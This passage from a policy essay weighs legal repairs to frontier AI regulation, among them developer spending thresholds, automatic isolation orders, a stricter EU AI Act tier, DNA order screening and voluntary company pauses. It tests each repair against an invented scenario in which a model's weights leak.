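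Capability triggers also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding them brings legal duties, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring a broad group of developers to run the test and basing the heavy duties on the result. For example, a short test for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP would catch C. But developers would have to test each of the 165 or so models that may exceed that level by the end of 2028, and the expense would be hardest on small firms. If officials keep the questions secret to stop developers from training for them, a start-up also can't tell in advance whether the law will apply to it.

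### Duties for developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the company. Their paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, includes sample wording for a law that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Counting planned spending improves on California's revenue test, which can leave a fast-growing firm outside the strictest duties for months.

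Such a law doesn't have to define what counts as a new model. A covered company might have to report, at regular intervals, any major new capability it had found in anything it was training, storing or using. It might also have to report a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether it called that decision a new release or a change to the surrounding software. The law could cover risks that don't belong to any single model. For example, a company might have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent and a weaker one that knows unpublished details about biological threats, and neither might be very dangerous until somebody connects them. A rule about models also wouldn't cover the theft of a powerful training method.

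This repair helps a rule cover a capability jump, including one that comes from better software after training. It helps little when costs collapse. If C's developer spends $30 million a year, the law doesn't apply to it, however well C can hack. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities might spread to many models behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that case.

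A company could try to stay below $1 billion by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. But courts and regulators already treat related firms as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and evasion would probably be easy to spot because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier. The main advantage of this approach is that it costs small firms almost nothing. Large companies bear the cost because they must report even on harmless work, though they may gain if customers take regulation as a sign of quality.

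### Earlier duties and standing powers

A better trigger achieves little if the requirements begin only on release day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed federal legislation that would also cover what companies do before release. One of its principles would require a company to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally.

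If the EU adopted a similar duty and gave companies two days to report a dangerous test result, the Commission in the earlier timetable would learn of the ability on day 2 instead of day 90. Its 67-day procedure would then end on day 69, three weeks before release. But officials would hold details of unreleased models, which thieves and rival governments would want. Lawyers would also argue about when a test becomes "use". A laboratory may produce hundreds of experimental versions of a model, and if it has to report on all of them, the report of a dangerous result could go unread among the rest.

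Continuous evaluation would help with the pile. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has given staff from the evaluation organisations METR and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. An evaluator who works inside the company can notice an ability weeks before anyone writes a formal report. This helps the authority only if the evaluator is free to tell it, and an evaluator who depends on the company for access may hesitate. Goemans and colleagues also suggest that evaluators could make their work more manageable by asking what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than the most the model could ever do. The answer goes out of date when those resources get cheaper, so somebody has to repeat the work.

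Even prompt information is useless to an authority that has no power to act on it. Legislators can grant the power in advance and specify what triggers it. On American stock exchanges, for example, trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, and nobody has to decide whether the fall is serious. An AI law might require a developer to isolate a model for 14 days while officials examine it, if the model passes a stated danger level or the developer discovers a theft.

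The obvious drawback is false alarms. Suppose officials test 205 models in a year, five of them dangerous. The test catches four of the five and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 200. The automatic order then stops 14 models, ten of which are harmless. Interrupting ten harmless projects for 14 days may be tolerable, but banning each for six months would not be.

Governments could also misuse the power, for instance by setting the danger level just below a disliked company's next model. Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases and internal use, under a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary or secretive decisions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the power but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because nobody can measure these risks well. A short automatic order partly avoids the dispute, because officials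 don't have to judge the risk until the order is about to expire. They should have to justify any extension to a court and publish as much of their reasoning as they safely can.

### A stricter tier for the most dangerous models

Another repair is to leave most of a law unchanged and add heavier duties for the riskiest models. *Advanced AI* (Juijn, 2024), written for the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, proposed that the EU add a third tier to the AI Act for models with "severe systemic risk". Models above 10²⁶ FLOP would be presumed to pose such risk, and the Commission could designate equally capable models below that level.

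The duties would begin before training. Outside evaluators would check whether the company's security was good enough and whether its methods for controlling the model suited the model's expected abilities. During training, AI Office staff would test saved versions of the model on the company's premises. Juijn reasoned that the Act relies on correction after release, which can't undo a leak. Hackers could steal a model in the last stages of training and post it online, and the AI Office might never learn who had built it.

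This is one of the few repairs that could prevent a leak instead of responding to one. It helps much less with a cost collapse, because nobody checks a developer below the threshold in advance, and a model is designated only after somebody notices it.

Juijn expected the proposed tier to cover a handful of companies, but Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, which would be a heavy load for the AI Office's small evaluation unit. The Commission could raise the threshold, but the tier would then miss cheaper models sooner. Adding the tier would also require ordinary legislation, which took about two years in the earlier examples. Juijn suggested using the code of practice in the meantime, though a company can refuse to sign it.

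### Preparing for models that nobody can recall

Once a model is freely available, changing the developer's duties cannot recall it. The remaining repairs apply to people who still control some of what happens next.

Hosting companies are one such group. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing models in use, such as monitoring, and found that 15 rely on technology that major providers already operate commercially. A hosting company can keep some of these controls in place even after a customer has removed the model's own safeguards. None of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The drawback is a loss of privacy, because checking individual requests reveals far more about a customer than checking who has rented a large cluster.

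Everyone else can prepare in the time before a dangerous ability spreads. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner (2025) calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She considers using it well more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop the ability from spreading at all. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, the buffer starts when somebody first demonstrates the ability, usually at high cost.

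A tester can estimate how long it will take for falling prices to make an attack affordable to more people. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 in model use when researchers first demonstrate it, and a small criminal gang can spend $500. If prices fall 13-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, the hundredfold fall takes about 22 months (ln 100 ÷ ln 13 = 1.8 years). That estimate was wrong for compute thresholds, but it fits here because the gang pays to run a model, not to train one. A sudden tenfold price cut would shorten the wait to about 11 months. A leak wouldn't change the price much, but it would give attackers a model that can't refuse or report them, so those who could already afford the attack could start immediately.

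Defenders can then test how well they use the buffer. The software maintainers in the earlier example needed five months, including a month's wait for access. If they had access on launch day and could do the work in two months, they would finish in time whenever the lag was at least two months. Their programme would then work even if the usual lag were halved, but not if there were a leak on launch day.

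Faster fixes also carry risks. A rushed update can disrupt the hospital or bank it was supposed to protect, so organisations need a way to test updates and reverse bad ones. Early access goes to those on the list of trusted defenders, usually large companies, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have to wait. Each addition to the list also makes a leak slightly more likely.

For biological weapons, the order for materials is a useful place to intervene. Companies that make DNA can compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. These checks don't depend on which model gave the customer the idea or whether anyone regulates that model, and the supplier can refuse the order before shipping anything. They fail if a buyer finds a supplier that doesn't screen, splits an order among several suppliers, or uses a redesigned sequence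 that the software doesn't recognise. Screening also delays legitimate researchers when the software wrongly flags their orders, and small suppliers have to buy and run the software.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in November that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and must become central. They still want a portfolio of defences, and they accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already pointed out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which systems people develop becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who mostly want to regulate large developers, would also invest massively in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous abilities spread.

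"Most neglected" may now need some qualification, because the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). But committing money doesn't by itself get systems updated, so Kapoor and colleagues may still be right that the work itself is neglected. Resilience is probably the repair least likely to be wasted, since better-protected hospitals also withstand attackers who don't use AI. But it is expensive, and hospitals have to do much of the work while the developers who created the risk carry on as before. It might even encourage developers to release models sooner because they assume society is ready.

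### What company pauses buy

Companies can create a buffer themselves. On 30 November Amodei described three separate voluntary steps by Anthropic. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

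The AI Futures Project modelled two of these steps. The pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the six weeks, so the company can start the delayed run with better methods than it would have had in November. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the wait would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

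The estimate is a fair objection to the claim that six weeks of delay means six weeks of extra safety, but slowing progress wasn't the delay's main purpose. Anthropic said it wanted time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. If six weeks of security work prevents one theft, it achieves something no regulator could in the 60-day case.

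Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. In Lifland's model, the wait delays fully automated research by about two months and the later milestone by 3.5 to 5 months. This generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. The length also matters to officials. If the Commission learned of a model on day 0, its 67-day procedure would fit within a 90-day wait but overrun a 60-day one by a week. A 14-day wait would end two days before the company had to answer the Commission's first questions.

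Amodei and Lifland disagree about the next step. Amodei prefers to block a model's training or use until its safeguards catch up, because that rewards companies for making safer technology. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. With a cap, nobody has to judge whether a particular model is safe, but it slows harmless research, and someone has to verify that companies comply.

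A company that pauses voluntarily loses ground to its competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That gives every company a reason to end its pause early. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises within the past two years. If the companies agreed to slow down together, competition authorities might object. A tester should therefore treat a company pause as a bonus and check whether the rule works without it.

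### The 60-day case with repairs in place

In the 60-day case, the laboratory's weights leaked on day 20, attacks began on day 30, and on day 45 a small firm started selling an equally capable model and published its cheap training method.

| Repair | What improves | What still goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third tier, with a security check before training | The laboratory may never lose the weights | The small firm's 10²⁵ FLOP is a tenth of the threshold |
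| Two-day report and automatic 14-day isolation | The laboratory isolates the model on day 2 | The order expires on day 16, four days before the leak |
| Access for software maintainers from day 2 | They finish by day 122 instead of day 170 | Attacks begin on day 30 |
| Compulsory capability test before sale | The small firm has to test its model before day 45 | It can ignore the law, or publish the method without selling a model |
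| Duties for developers that spend over $1 billion | The laboratory has to protect its methods as well as its models | The small firm spends too little to qualify |

The second row is a good reason to test repairs again. A 14-day order seems cautious but still fails unless officials have evidence by day 16 that justifies an extension. Legislators should make sure that officials can finish enough of an evaluation to defend an extension before the first order runs out. They shouldn't choose 30 days just because the invented leak came on day 20, since a real one could come at any time.

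The maintainers would have to finish within 28 days to beat the attackers, but they need four months. Early access and automatic isolation work better together, because isolation may postpone the leak while the maintainers work. None of the repairs stops the small firm from publishing its method. A law against publishing research would be the most direct remedy, but it would restrict much harmless science and, in the United States, probably violate the First Amendment, so the best repair here is to prepare for the copies.

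### The case for leaving the rules alone

Someone who accepts all of these test results might still change nothing, because a law written for a rare disaster applies every day and in most years produces only reports, delays and false alarms. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that extraordinary powers need stronger justification because they impose extraordinary burdens. Its example is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even then, enforcement was feasible partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is much harder to obtain than a copy of a model's weights.

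Legislatures can also move quickly when they have to. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. In 2008 Congress passed a $700 billion rescue for the financial system within two weeks of the Treasury's request, even though the House first voted it down. In the 60-day case, a law passed six days after the leak would be in place on day 26, before the first attacks. Until then, courts can hold a careless company liable for the harm it causes.

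This argument succeeds against some repairs. A permanent power to halt any model for months based on one test would do too much damage in ordinary years. The argument is weaker against repairs that impose little burden when nothing happens, such as a duty to report a few kinds of test result or a list of maintainers approved in advance.

Emergency laws are also risky because legislators who write them in a week tend to grant broad powers, which can last. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2006 Congress made most of its temporary surveillance powers permanent. A narrow power with an expiry date, debated in a quiet year, is probably safer for civil liberties than whatever a frightened legislature would pass. The lack of a specific law does not guarantee restraint either. In June the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market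 with a letter based on export law.

Some preparations have to be made before a crisis. A legislature can create a legal power in six days, but it can't train evaluators or measure how close last month's models were to a dangerous ability. Liability comes even later, and a start-up with $30 million can't pay for a catastrophe. Amodei argues that AI regulation should add to existing liability and that compliance shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but says it isn't enough on its own.

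Every repair should be tested against a year in which nothing unusual happens, a test suggested by the arguments of people who would leave the rules alone. Before adopting a repair, legislators can count the reports officials would read in such a year, the harmless models the repair would delay and the firms that would need a lawyer. If the automatic isolation order stops ten harmless models, they can raise the danger level or shorten the order, then run the 60-day case again to see what they have given up.
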